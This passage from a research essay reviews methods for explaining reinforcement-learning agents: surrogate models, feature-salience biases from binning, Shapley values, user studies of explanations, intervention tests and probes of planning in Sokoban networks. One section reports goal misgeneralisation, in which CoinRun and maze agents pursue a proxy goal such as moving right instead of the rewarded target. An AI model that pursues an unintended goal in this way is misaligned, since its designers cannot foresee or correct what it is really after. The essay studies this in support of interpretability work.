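The agent ignores all three features, yet maturity ranks highest, and the ranking follows the number of bins. Statisticians have found the same bias in random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) showed that the usual importance scores are unreliable when features differ in their number of categories. *The revival of the Gini importance?* explains that a feature with many possible split points has more chances to produce a split that looks good, even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome. *Exploitation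 of surrogate variables in random forests for unbiased analysis* found that a newer importance score still favoured features with many categories in simulations where no feature mattered.

Scoring on held-out data removes this advantage, because knowing the year doesn't help predict a coin toss. Maree and Omlin don't report using held-out data for this comparison.

### A clock that the policy ignores

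The test can mislead even with unlimited data, because a surrogate can represent one feature better than another. Suppose an agent buys when a market signal is up and sells when it is down, and the signal is up half the time. The agent's input also includes a clock that reads "early" or "late". The policy ignores the clock, but the signal is mostly down early and up late, so the clock matches the signal 90 percent of the time.

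The person building the surrogate includes the clock unchanged but bins the market signal with a badly chosen threshold. The binned signal matches the true signal only 80 percent of the time. Its errors are independent of the clock's and equally common in both directions.

| Features in the surrogate | Action entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 |
| Binned signal only | 0.72 |
| Clock only | 0.47 |
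| Both | 0.36 |

The last figure is a weighted average of two cases. The clock and the bin agree in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of steps, and are then right 97 percent of the time, which leaves 0.18 bits of uncertainty. In the other 26 percent they disagree, and the clock is right 69 percent of the time, which leaves 0.89 bits. The average is 0.74 × 0.18 + 0.26 × 0.89 = 0.36 bits.

Removing the clock therefore raises the action entropy by 0.36 bits, and removing the binned signal raises it by 0.10 bits. The clock looks more than three times as important as the signal, although the policy uses only the signal. If the signal were binned with a single threshold set too high, all the errors would be in one direction, but the clock would still rank first, with 0.31 bits against 0.18 for the signal.

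With a perfectly placed threshold, removing the clock loses no information, while removing the signal loses 0.47 bits. The clock ranks above the signal until the bin matches the signal more than 90 percent of the time. So the test compares how well the surrogate's versions of the features predict the action, which is useful for forecasting this agent in this market. In a market that rises early and falls late, forecasts based on the clock would be wrong most of the time.

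### Is portfolio maturity the feature that matters?

Portfolio maturity tracks the passage of time, and the investment study meets all the conditions of the example. The middle RSI bin runs from 0.3 to 0.7, so if a network changes its purchases when RSI passes 0.5, the surrogate can't capture the change. The 28 maturity bins, by contrast, track time closely.

The single market history adds to the problem, because the bin for 2008 also identifies a year of falling markets. The year would therefore predict purchases whether the agent reacted to the crash or followed a fixed timetable.

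If Maree and Omlin judged the effect of the bins by replaying the chain, merging the years would have disrupted the replay for every agent whose purchases change over time, because the years keep the sequence in order. This would happen even if the network had never received maturity as an input. The finding also can't hold for all five agents, because the extraversion agent bought stocks every month. Its action entropy is therefore zero with any bins, and no feature can be salient for it.

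The finding may still be right for the other four. The conscientiousness agent switches once from property to mortgage payments, as one would expect from a policy that uses maturity. But the published evidence can't distinguish such a policy from one that responds to the market.

### Experiments that changed the bins

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test on reinforcement learning agents in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They developed an alternative to Hayes and Shah's method of describing a policy in words. Their program sorts each feature's values into levels such as "low" and "high", summarises when the agent takes each action, and turns the summary into rules that can act in the agent's place. They tested it on deep Q-networks for three standard control tasks and on an agent that tilts the antennas of simulated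 mobile-phone masts.

They compared two ways of placing a single threshold on each feature. One uses the median of the recorded values. The other fits a small decision tree that predicts the action from that feature alone and uses the tree's split as the threshold. The table gives the percentage of recorded steps in which the rules gave the same action as the network.

| Task | Median threshold | Tree threshold |
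|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 33.8 | 49.0 |
| MountainCar | 68.3 | 81.8 |
| Antenna tilt | 67.1 | 78.2 |

Both columns use the same agents, features and number of levels, so moving the thresholds alone changed agreement by up to 15 percentage points. Terra and colleagues fitted and tested the tree thresholds on the same recordings, which gives those thresholds a slight advantage, but this can't explain much of the difference because there is only one threshold per feature and there are about 10,000 steps.

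Averaged over the four tasks, the rules' F1 score rose from 59.1 with two levels to 75.1 with five or six, then fell to 74.3 with seven. This score combines how many of an action's uses the rules predict with how often they are right when they predict that action. The share of situations that no rule covered grew from 2.1 to 6.7 percent. The F1 score might have peaked earlier on held-out recordings.

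The best number of levels also depends on whether the experimenter judges the bins by reward or by agreement with the network. On the antenna task, rules with six levels and tree thresholds matched the network in 80.2 percent of steps and earned a total reward of 10.10. Rules with two levels and median thresholds matched it in 70.4 percent of steps but earned 10.88, closer to the network's 11.08.

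Terra and colleagues changed the levels of all features together, so their results don't rank the features. But one of their refinement methods moves one threshold at a time and keeps each move that raises the F1 score. The change in score from each move would show how sensitive the rules are to the feature being adjusted, but they report only the overall improvement, from 75.1 to 76.2 with six levels. They also warn that a threshold that improves the score may conflict with an expert's vocabulary. A radio engineer might call a signal-to-noise ratio "high" above 13 decibels, while a boundary at 10 fits the data better.

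Two studies of ordinary classifiers measured how binning changes the apparent importance of a single feature. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) predicted people's incomes from census data and explained the predictions with SHAP. They sorted age into different numbers of bins and trained a new classifier each time, much as one would refit a surrogate. The average importance of age rose with the number of bins, and for some people its rank shifted by up to 20 places. They also showed that someone could choose the bin boundaries to make age look unimportant, without retraining the classifier.

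Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept one trained classifier fixed and rounded age to the midpoint of its bin before the classifier received it. He used 3, 5 or 10 bins, of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and explained the same 120 predictions each time. Because SHAP relies on random sampling, he also measured how much the importance of age changed when he reran it unchanged. Binning changed the importance of age by 2.4 to 59 times that amount. With LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, binning changed the importance of age more than rerunning did in only two of the six cases.

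Patel found that the ranking of features barely changed. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, but the two results measure different things. Patel reports medians over 12 features, while the 20-place fall reported by Hwang and colleagues is an extreme case. They also split categories such as race into several features each, so a feature could fall further in the ranking, and they retrained the classifier.

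### Controls for a bin test

Patel's repeated runs suggest a control for policy surrogates. Refitting the surrogate with the same bins on a different set of recordings would show how much the score changes by chance. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues had a similar safeguard in their random Overcooked agent.

A fair comparison also needs the same number of bins for each feature. The investment models could divide maturity into three periods to match the three bins for RSI. The experimenter could then hold back whole years, since a surrogate built without 2008 would still have entries for the middle period. Equal numbers of bins don't guarantee equally good thresholds, so the experimenter should try several for each feature, choose among them on one part of the recordings, and report the score on another.

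Shuffling a feature's bin labels among the recorded steps and then refitting shows how much salience the feature would have by chance with that many bins. This test is less reliable for monthly data, because an agent that changes its purchases once in 28 years will seem to follow almost anything that changes slowly, and a random shuffle destroys slow changes. Shifting the whole series of market readings forward by several years keeps its slow changes but breaks its link with the agent's actions.

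Correlated features should be removed together as well as one at a time. If the clock matched the signal perfectly and the threshold were exact, removing either the clock or the signal would change nothing, so both would look irrelevant. Removing both, however, would raise the action entropy by one bit.

The clock example passes most of these controls. Both of its features have two bins, the data are unlimited, and the clock predicts the action in held-out periods of the same market. A better threshold would expose the error, but only if the experimenter happened to try one.

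### Changing what the network receives

A more reliable control is to change one feature in the network's input and see whether the action changes. In the example, reversing the clock never changes the action, while reversing the market signal always does. For the investment agents, one could hold the market indicators fixed in each of the 336 months and substitute 28 values of maturity, which would take only 9,408 queries per agent. Varying the market indicators in the same way would show which feature the networks respond to more.

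Patel's rounding procedure can also test the discretiser by replacing one feature with the midpoint of its bin, passing the result to the policy network, and counting how often the action changes. In his income data, rounding age changed the predicted class for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of people. A high count for RSI would show that its bins discard information the investment network uses.

*STACHE* (2025) searches for the smallest change that makes a policy choose a different action. Starting from one state, it queries the policy on neighbouring states and keeps expanding the search as long as the action stays the same. This gives the region where the action is stable and a list of the nearest states where it changes. In one example, an agent driving a taxi on a grid has reached a passenger. Moving either the taxi or the passenger to a neighbouring position changes the trained agent's action from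 picking up to driving, so the decision depends on both positions, as it should. The published experiments use only small worlds with discrete states.

As with Sieusahai and Guzdial's altered images, the main difficulty is that a changed input may be unlike anything in the training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) showed this for shuffled inputs in a simulation with ten features, two of them correlated. Importance scores were accurate for linear models but could be very misleading for random forests and neural networks. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricting the shuffles so that the altered data stay close to the original distribution, and reports that this is much better at identifying the features that generated the data. A bin test avoids the problem because it refits the surrogate to situations that actually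 occurred.

In the investment case, the unfamiliar combinations are at least realistic. No agent saw the market of 1999 with a maturity of 0.8, but a real customer could easily be near the end of a savings plan in such a market. The network's output for that customer might be arbitrary, which the bank would want to know.

Puri, Verma and colleagues developed a saliency method for agents that estimate the value of each action. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, call it SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. For chess, it removes one piece from the board and asks the engine to value the available moves again. It then calculates

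Δp = P(s,â) − P(s',â)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1/(1 + D)

where s is the original position, s' the altered one and â the chosen move. P converts the move values into positive shares that add up to one, so Δp is the share that the chosen move loses. D measures how much the other moves change relative to one another. A piece scores highly if its removal makes the chosen move less attractive and leaves the comparison among the other moves much as it was.

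In one position, the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so two earlier methods marked that queen as important. SARFA doesn't, because the bishop move's value relative to the other moves hardly changes. It does mark the knight that protects White's other bishop, since the trap would fail without that knight.

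On 100 chess puzzles, SARFA identified the pieces that three strong players had marked as important more accurately than the earlier methods did. This shows that the maps make sense to chess players, but the engine may rely on different pieces. In a separate test, 40 players solved 57 percent of puzzles without a map, 72 percent with SARFA's maps, and 41 and 25 percent with maps from the earlier methods.

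Two properties of the formula limit its use elsewhere. When an agent has two actions, like the cleaning robot, there is only one other action, so D is always zero and the score depends on Δp alone. The shares also depend on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward changes the saliency scores even though the best action stays the same. SARFA explains one decision at a time, whereas a bin test covers all the recorded behaviour.

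### Shapley values for a policy

Removing features one at a time gives misleading results when they overlap. Shapley values deal with this by adding features in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes. For an action with two features, the clock's share is

φ(clock) = ½ [v(clock) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(signal)]

where v is the probability of the action when only the features in brackets are known. The shares always add up to v(both) − v(none).

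A policy network needs all its inputs, so v needs a definition for when a feature is unknown. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, discuss two options. The conditional version averages the policy's action probabilities over the states the agent visits that share the known values. The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from any state the agent visits, even if the resulting combination never occurs.

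In the clock example, take a step in which the signal is up, the clock reads "late" and the agent buys. With neither feature known, the probability of buying is 0.5. Given the signal, it is 1. In the conditional version, it is 0.9 given only the clock, because the signal is up in 90 percent of late steps. The clock then receives ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.2, and the signal 0.3. In the marginal version, the clock is treated as independent of the signal, so the clock receives 0 and the signal 0.5.

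| Test | Clock | Market signal |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the surrogate, poor threshold | 0.36 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Removal from the surrogate, exact threshold | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Actions changed by reversing the input | 0% | 100% |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 0.5 |

The conditional Shapley values and the removal tests measure how much a feature helps an observer predict the action, while reversing the input and the marginal Shapley values measure how the policy responds to the feature. A bank can use the first kind of measure to forecast an agent's actions in familiar conditions, but it needs the second kind to find out whether the agent responds to the market at all.

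Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version. They argue that trained networks rarely ignore a feature completely, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation. In their example, a car encounters two road signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and always turns as the arrow directs. The conditional version divides the credit equally between direction and distance, because either is enough to identify the sign. The marginal version would give all the credit to direction, but it would have to query the policy about a sign reading "left, 10 miles", which the car never encounters.

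Shapley values can be calculated separately for the agent's behaviour and its outcomes. At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination and are equally long. The arrow determines which way the car turns but doesn't affect the total reward, so its Shapley value for the outcome is zero. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The correct turn is worth 9 points and a random choice averages 4, so the features that guide the turn share the difference of 5 points. Explaining predictions of the outcome requires a third calculation, since an observer may use the distance on the sign to estimate the journey's length even if the car ignores it. The importance measure in Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs also concerns expected reward rather than the choice of action.

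The choice between the two versions can also affect what a surrogate contains. In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) build a readable policy from clusters of conditional Shapley values, much as Qian and Zhao later did with Shapley values for Atari agents. They report that these policies preserve the original networks' performance in two classic control tasks. But a feature that the network ignores can still have a nonzero conditional Shapley value, and so affect which states the method groups together.

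## Experiments with people: do surrogates help anyone understand an agent?

Researchers usually call a surrogate readable because it is small or because its states have familiar names. Topin and Veloso, for example, pointed to how slowly their graphs grow. Madumal and colleagues (2020) reply in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that only experiments with people can show whether such graphs work as explanations.

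Some experiments test whether an explanation helps people predict the agent's next action or judge when it will fail, while others measure reported trust and satisfaction. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues combine a surrogate decision tree with a causal graph. They train the tree on recorded states and actions and give it no more leaves than the agent has actions. The causal graph shows which quantities affect which others when the agent takes a given action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for instance, having barracks leads to more soldiers, who destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

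To explain an action, the program collects the tests on the tree's path to that action, drops any that aren't on the action's causal chain, and adds the goal at the end of the chain. A recurrent network also predicts the distal action, which is the later action that the present one makes possible. For example, the explanation might be that the agent trains a marine because it has too few units, and so that it can attack and destroy more of the enemy. The idea of including a later action came from a preliminary study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour and often mentioned what it would do afterwards.

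The main experiment had 90 participants from the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Most had little experience of StarCraft II. Each saw three scenarios, with a different type of explanation for each: video only, causal explanations from an earlier method, or the new distal explanations. Participants watched clips of the agent and could ask why it did or didn't take an action. They then watched four new clips and, for each one, picked the agent's next action from three options or answered "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

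| Scenario | Video only | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: destroy the enemy's base | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue: bring back a missing unit | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Collaborative: help the agent build | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(One row of the published results gives the causal score in the adversarial scenario as 50, but the test statistic in that row fits 53.)

Random guessing among three actions is right 33 percent of the time, so the video alone taught people little about the adversarial agent. Distal explanations beat video alone in all three scenarios, but their advantage over causal explanations was statistically significant only in the collaborative scenario, where participants were asked what they themselves would do next. That question measures whether people can support the agent, and an explanation that names a later action may nearly state the answer. When people predicted the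 agent's actions, the advantage over causal explanations could be due to chance.

The published test statistics match a calculation that treats all 120 answers per condition as independent, although they came from 30 people who each gave four. Madumal and colleagues also ran t-tests, which confirm the advantage of distal explanations over video alone, but the advantage of causal explanations over video alone in the adversarial scenario is no longer significant (p = 0.056, compared with 0.019).

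The experiment can't show how much the surrogate tree contributed, because the distal explanations added the tree and the later action together. Participants never saw the tree, only sentences based on it. In the adversarial scenario, the agent had four actions, so the tree had at most four leaves and three tests. Madumal and colleagues compared trees of different sizes only by computer. The small tree predicted the StarCraft agent's action 97 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a tree of unlimited size. On five standard benchmarks, the two were within four percentage points. Madumal and colleagues expect people to find the small tree easier to understand, but they didn't test this.

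### Reading the tree itself

Qian and Zhao showed participants a tree they had fitted to 36 boundary states from a PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning had to work out which action the tree would give in each of four game states. Qian and Zhao recorded accuracy, response time and, at the end, each person's trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but the main text gives no figures for any of the three measures.

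The design also has no comparison condition, so even a high score wouldn't show that the explanations helped. Explanations can even make people worse at a task. In Puri and colleagues' chess experiment, players solved fewer puzzles with two of the saliency methods than with no explanation.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used the same design with 50 participants and a tree fitted to all the recorded states. The paper presents the results as charts and prints the four questions. One question gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. These features match the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, which tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three conditions hold, so the answer is action 7.

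Someone who had never seen Ms. Pac-Man could answer this correctly by comparing three pairs of numbers. The task therefore tests whether people can follow a tree, which they must do to use it but can do without understanding the agent.

The new *ReShap* tree first tests feature 13, but none of the questions gives a value for that feature. Participants may therefore have worked with the earlier tree, in which case their answers provide no evidence about the new one. The published version of the new tree also stops after three levels, so it has at most eight leaves, while the reported game scores are for the full tree.

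In both studies, an answer counts as correct if it matches the tree, even if the network would have acted differently. A person who reads a tree perfectly can therefore predict the network only as often as the tree agrees with it. Qian and Zhao's Road Runner tree matched its network in 54.7 percent of states, so a perfect reader would mispredict the agent almost half the time.

### Interpreting a whole graph

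CAPS, a method by McCalmon and colleagues, gives people a graph of abstract states with plain-language labels. According to Saulières, the graph also highlights the states that matter most, based on the agent's action probabilities. McCalmon and colleagues report that people given this graph interpreted the agents' policies accurately 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the next best method.

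This difference, 80 percent against 10, is by far the largest in any of these experiments. The 10 percent is surprisingly low, since guessing would score higher on a multiple-choice question with fewer than ten options. Either the questions were hard to answer by guessing, or the other method's explanations misled people. It is also unclear which part of CAPS helped, because it combines plain-language labels with a different way of grouping states. Putting the same kind of labels on the competing graph would separate the two effects.

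*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used abstract policy graphs as the baseline in a more recent experiment, which concerned teams of agents that each follow their own policy. Twenty participants used both a new type of summary, called HDS, and a display that placed the agents' policy graphs side by side and highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks. They answered questions about coordination between the agents better with HDS. A likely reason is that separate graphs leave the reader to work out which steps happen together and which agent has to wait for another. The result is about teams, so a single agent's graph might still be a good explanation of that agent.

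### Judging when an agent will fail

Predicting ordinary actions is a poor test of whether someone can foresee failures, because failures are usually rare. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one situation out of 50, a person who always expects the right action will be correct 98 percent of the time and miss every failure. Neither Madumal and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues asked participants to predict failures.

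*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to this outcome, although it uses visual examples of behaviour rather than surrogates. In its experiment, 82 Mechanical Turk workers judged what different agents could and couldn't do. The experiment compared eleven ways of choosing the examples, such as picking frequent or infrequent situations, or moments when the agent was certain or uncertain.

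The same test would be harder for a surrogate, because surrogates are often least accurate in rare situations. The machine extracted from the Breakout network never presses fire after clearing the first wall, so its readers would expect a failure that the network doesn't have. Readers can also miss a failure that the agent does have. The cook that held finished soup never served it, but its policy graph had no state for that situation, so a reader might have expected the agent to serve the soup.

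### Trust and satisfaction

A good explanation of a bad agent should reduce people's trust in it. For example, the cleaning robot kept cleaning in four of the 40 steps in which its battery was low. An owner who learns this from the action table understands the robot better and has reason to trust it less. If a study counts higher trust as success, this explanation would fail, while one that left out the four steps might pass.

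Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to what people have learned, such as clear writing or a task that felt easy. In the study of HDS and policy graphs, participants found out how many questions they had answered correctly before rating the summaries, so their ratings may partly reflect their scores. Madumal and colleagues raise a similar concern about an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2016) on explanations in human-robot teams. Participants reported more trust, but it was unclear whether they had understood the system.

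In Madumal and colleagues' results, ratings and performance diverged. Participants given distal explanations answered 60 percent of the prediction questions correctly in the adversarial scenario and 80 percent in the rescue scenario. But the share of ratings that gave the top score for understanding was 46 percent in the adversarial scenario and 35 percent in the rescue scenario. The ratings therefore can't replace the prediction test. The scenarios differ in other ways, and different people saw each one with these explanations, so the results don't show that better understanding lowers ratings.

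*From Actions to Words* (2025), a larger experiment, found a similar gap. It compared summaries written by a language model with those from HIGHLIGHTS, a standard method that makes a video of important moments in an agent's recorded behaviour. The 200 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw summaries of three agents in a small grid world. One agent pursued the goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. Although 75.5 percent of participants preferred the text, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats when they had to match a summary to one of three short videos of agents. Readers of the text were more confident on one question.

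The comparison was with video, so it gives no direct evidence on whether a written summary is better than a graph or tree. But it suggests that when a method such as CAPS puts a policy into plain language, people may like the wording without learning more from it.

### Detecting misplaced trust

A trust rating of a single agent has no correct answer, so it can't show whether the trust is deserved. Both papers on Ms. Pac-Man describe a "trust calibration" task in which participants watch paired clips of the original policy and the surrogate and rate each, but in the experiments as described, participants rated only the tree. Even the paired clips would need a further check, such as whether people gave lower ratings to the policy that played worse. The three agents in *From Actions to Words* would suit this check well, since the random agent clearly deserves the least trust.

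Asking people to act on their trust gives a more direct measure. Suppose participants see 20 situations, including five in which the agent would fail, and decide each time whether to leave the agent in control or take over. One person takes over only in the five situations where the agent would fail. Another takes over in five situations that the agent would have handled well and leaves it in control during every failure. Both relied on the agent 15 times and might give it the same rating, but only the second person's trust was misplaced. Comparing the decisions of people who saw an explanation with those of people who didn't would show whether the explanation helped.

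Another control is to give some participants a false explanation, a surrogate fitted to a different agent but presented with the same layout and style of wording. If they reported as much trust as participants with the correct surrogate, the ratings would reflect the presentation. The experimenter could also choose states in which the correct surrogate and the agent disagree, where high confidence would be misplaced, then ask participants to predict the agent's action and rate their confidence, and score the predictions against what the agent does.

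Similar experiments could vary the size and fidelity of the surrogate while keeping the agent the same. Suppose people read a small tree correctly 95 percent of the time, and the tree agrees with the agent in 75 percent of states. They read a large tree correctly 60 percent of the time, but it agrees with the agent in 95 percent of states. If these errors are independent and never cancel out, people predict the agent correctly 71 percent of the time with the small tree and 57 percent with the large one. The less faithful tree would then be better for predicting ordinary actions, although it might still be worse for foreseeing rare failures. For policy graphs with intentions, the experimenter could instead vary the commitment threshold to find out whether people gain more from a few reliable explanations or from many less reliable ones.

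## What matching behaviour cannot show about what an agent has learned

A surrogate can match an agent on held-out recordings and help people predict its next action, yet still be wrong about what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. It also doesn't show how the network arrives at its actions. Both gaps arise because the surrogate's probabilities come only from counts of recorded steps, so two policies that choose the same actions in every recorded situation produce the same surrogate. We can't use the recordings to tell which policy produced them, because both policies give them the same probability. Collecting more recordings under the same conditions or testing on held-out ones doesn't change this.

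If an agent has k actions and m situations are missing from the recordings, kᵐ deterministic policies fit the recordings equally well. With four actions and ten missing situations, that is more than a million policies. Most of them are erratic, and an observer can reasonably prefer a simple one. But two simple rules may both fit. For example, the cleaning robot might be using either its battery level or the time since its last charge, and these rules may give different actions only once the battery wears out.

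Two policies can agree in every possible situation but compute their choices differently. A chess program could look up each move in an enormous table or find it by searching ahead. Nobody could tell which from the moves alone, but the difference matters to an engineer who wants to change the program, because editing one table entry affects one position, while editing the search may affect all of them.

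### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle levels they have not trained on. The player starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

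In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The reward was correct, but during training an agent earned the same amount whether its goal was to get the coin or to go to the right.

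A simplified surrogate shows why recordings from training could not have revealed this. Suppose its abstract states record only where the coin is relative to the player, and we use it to compare an agent that seeks the coin with one that always moves right.

| Position of coin | Both agents, training levels | Coin-seeker, new levels | Right-mover, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | Right | Right | Right |
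| Overhead | Never occurs | Climbs | Right |
| To the left | Never occurs | Left | Right |

A chain fitted to the training runs has the same states and probabilities for both agents, because the rows where they would differ are empty. The salience test from the discretisation experiments can't distinguish them either. The coin is always to the right in these runs, so removing its position from the surrogate loses no information, even for the agent that seeks it.

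The new levels separate the two hypotheses, but the score alone does so poorly. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent pursues the coin, because the coin often lies on the way and a baseline that chose at random among three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 percent. The agent's behaviour after missing the coin is more informative, as it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

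This behaviour fits the rule "go to the right", but the agent might instead be heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "go to the right". Each test like this rules out only the hypotheses that predict a different result.

The same experiment raises a problem for surrogates that use a value function, such as Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graphs. PPO trains a value estimator, the critic, alongside the policy. On 950 images, the critic's values were higher near the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. The values peaked just before the wall, although the policy went straight through. A graph that grouped states by these values could therefore make the wall look important to an agent that doesn't stop for it.

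### How much variety the recordings need

Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze where a mouse has to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

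Varied recordings can also distinguish the hypotheses for a surrogate, provided the few unusual levels are scored separately. If an agent seeks the coin and 2 percent of the recorded levels have it in an unusual place, a surrogate that ignores the coin can still match about 98 percent or more of the agent's actions overall.

The choice of predicates can also hide an ambiguity. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which suggests that it had learned the colour and not the shape. A surrogate with the predicate "target to the left" would describe the training runs well, but a reader could not tell from it which property of the target the agent recognised.

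### Testing explanations by changing the game

Moving the coin is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the environment. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used interventions to test explanations based on saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the 90 papers they searched. Forty of the claims proposed what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The evidence for one was additional saliency maps from repeated games, while researchers tested the other two by changing the input and observing the agent's response.

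Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents that played the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used ToyBox, a version of the games in which an experimenter can move any object. The game redraws the screen after each edit, so the image follows the game's rules, whereas blurring or masking pixels may produce an image that could never occur in the game.

In Breakout, the saliency map highlights a tunnel through the bricks, as if the agent were aiming the ball at it. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. It also didn't carry over when they mirrored the whole scene. These results undermine the map as evidence of aiming. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, though, because they measured saliency and not where the agent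 sent the ball.

In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player, and one explanation was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues edited the display in four ways: they fixed the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down. All four edits affected the reward, so the agent responded to the display. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, even though some edits harmed play much more than others. The correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

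The last hypothesis, which had seemed obvious from watching the saliency maps, was that the Amidar agent attends to enemies when they come close. Over 1,000 recorded frames, two of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation between distance and saliency, but in opposite directions. When Atrey and colleagues directly changed the enemies' positions, all five correlations were close to zero.

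### Turning a surrogate's claims into tests

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing explanations that an experiment could refute. Each should name the concept that matters, the representation the agent has supposedly learned, and the resulting behaviour. A surrogate already supplies much of this information. For example, the cleaning robot's table implies that the robot goes to the dock because its battery is low. This claim can be tested in four steps.

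1. Take recorded situations from one abstract state, such as the 36 steps in which the robot charged with a low battery.
2. Edit the simulator so that one predicate changes, here by raising the battery to 80 percent, and let it produce the new sensor readings.
3. Give the readings to the network and compare its action with the surrogate's entry for the new abstract state.
4. Make other edits that leave the abstract state unchanged, such as moving a chair, and check that the network's action probabilities stay the same.

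The surrogate predicts that the robot will clean in all 36 edited situations. If the robot cleans in 35, the explanation has passed a serious test. If it still heads for the dock in 30, it was probably following something else, such as the time since its last charge. The edits in step 4 test the discretiser by showing whether the network treats situations in the same group alike.

An experimenter can test the chain's forecasts in the same way, by restarting the simulator many times from an edited situation and comparing how often each outcome occurs with the probability the chain gives it.

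Some edits change more than the experimenter intends. Moving the Breakout bricks also changes the best place for the paddle, which is why Atrey and colleagues repeated the test with the ball and paddle moved too. Recurrent networks are harder to test because their memory still reflects what happened before the edit. Even a perfect result would only establish which inputs change the action. Finding out how the network computes the action requires looking inside it.

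### Inside a Sokoban player

The most detailed studies of this kind concern Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies are recurrent, process each observation several times before acting, and have a memory with the same grid layout as the board. Nobody gave them the rules of the game or a planning procedure, but they play better when they get extra time to compute, which suggests that they plan.

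*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for the plans. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. One probe used the 32 activations for a single square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed information about its future moves.

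The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a blocked one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions improved as the network continued to compute, but an action table would show only that the agent waited.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the activations. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of 200 levels that the agent solved by the long route, with random directions of similar size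 as a baseline.

| Route changed | Directions used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
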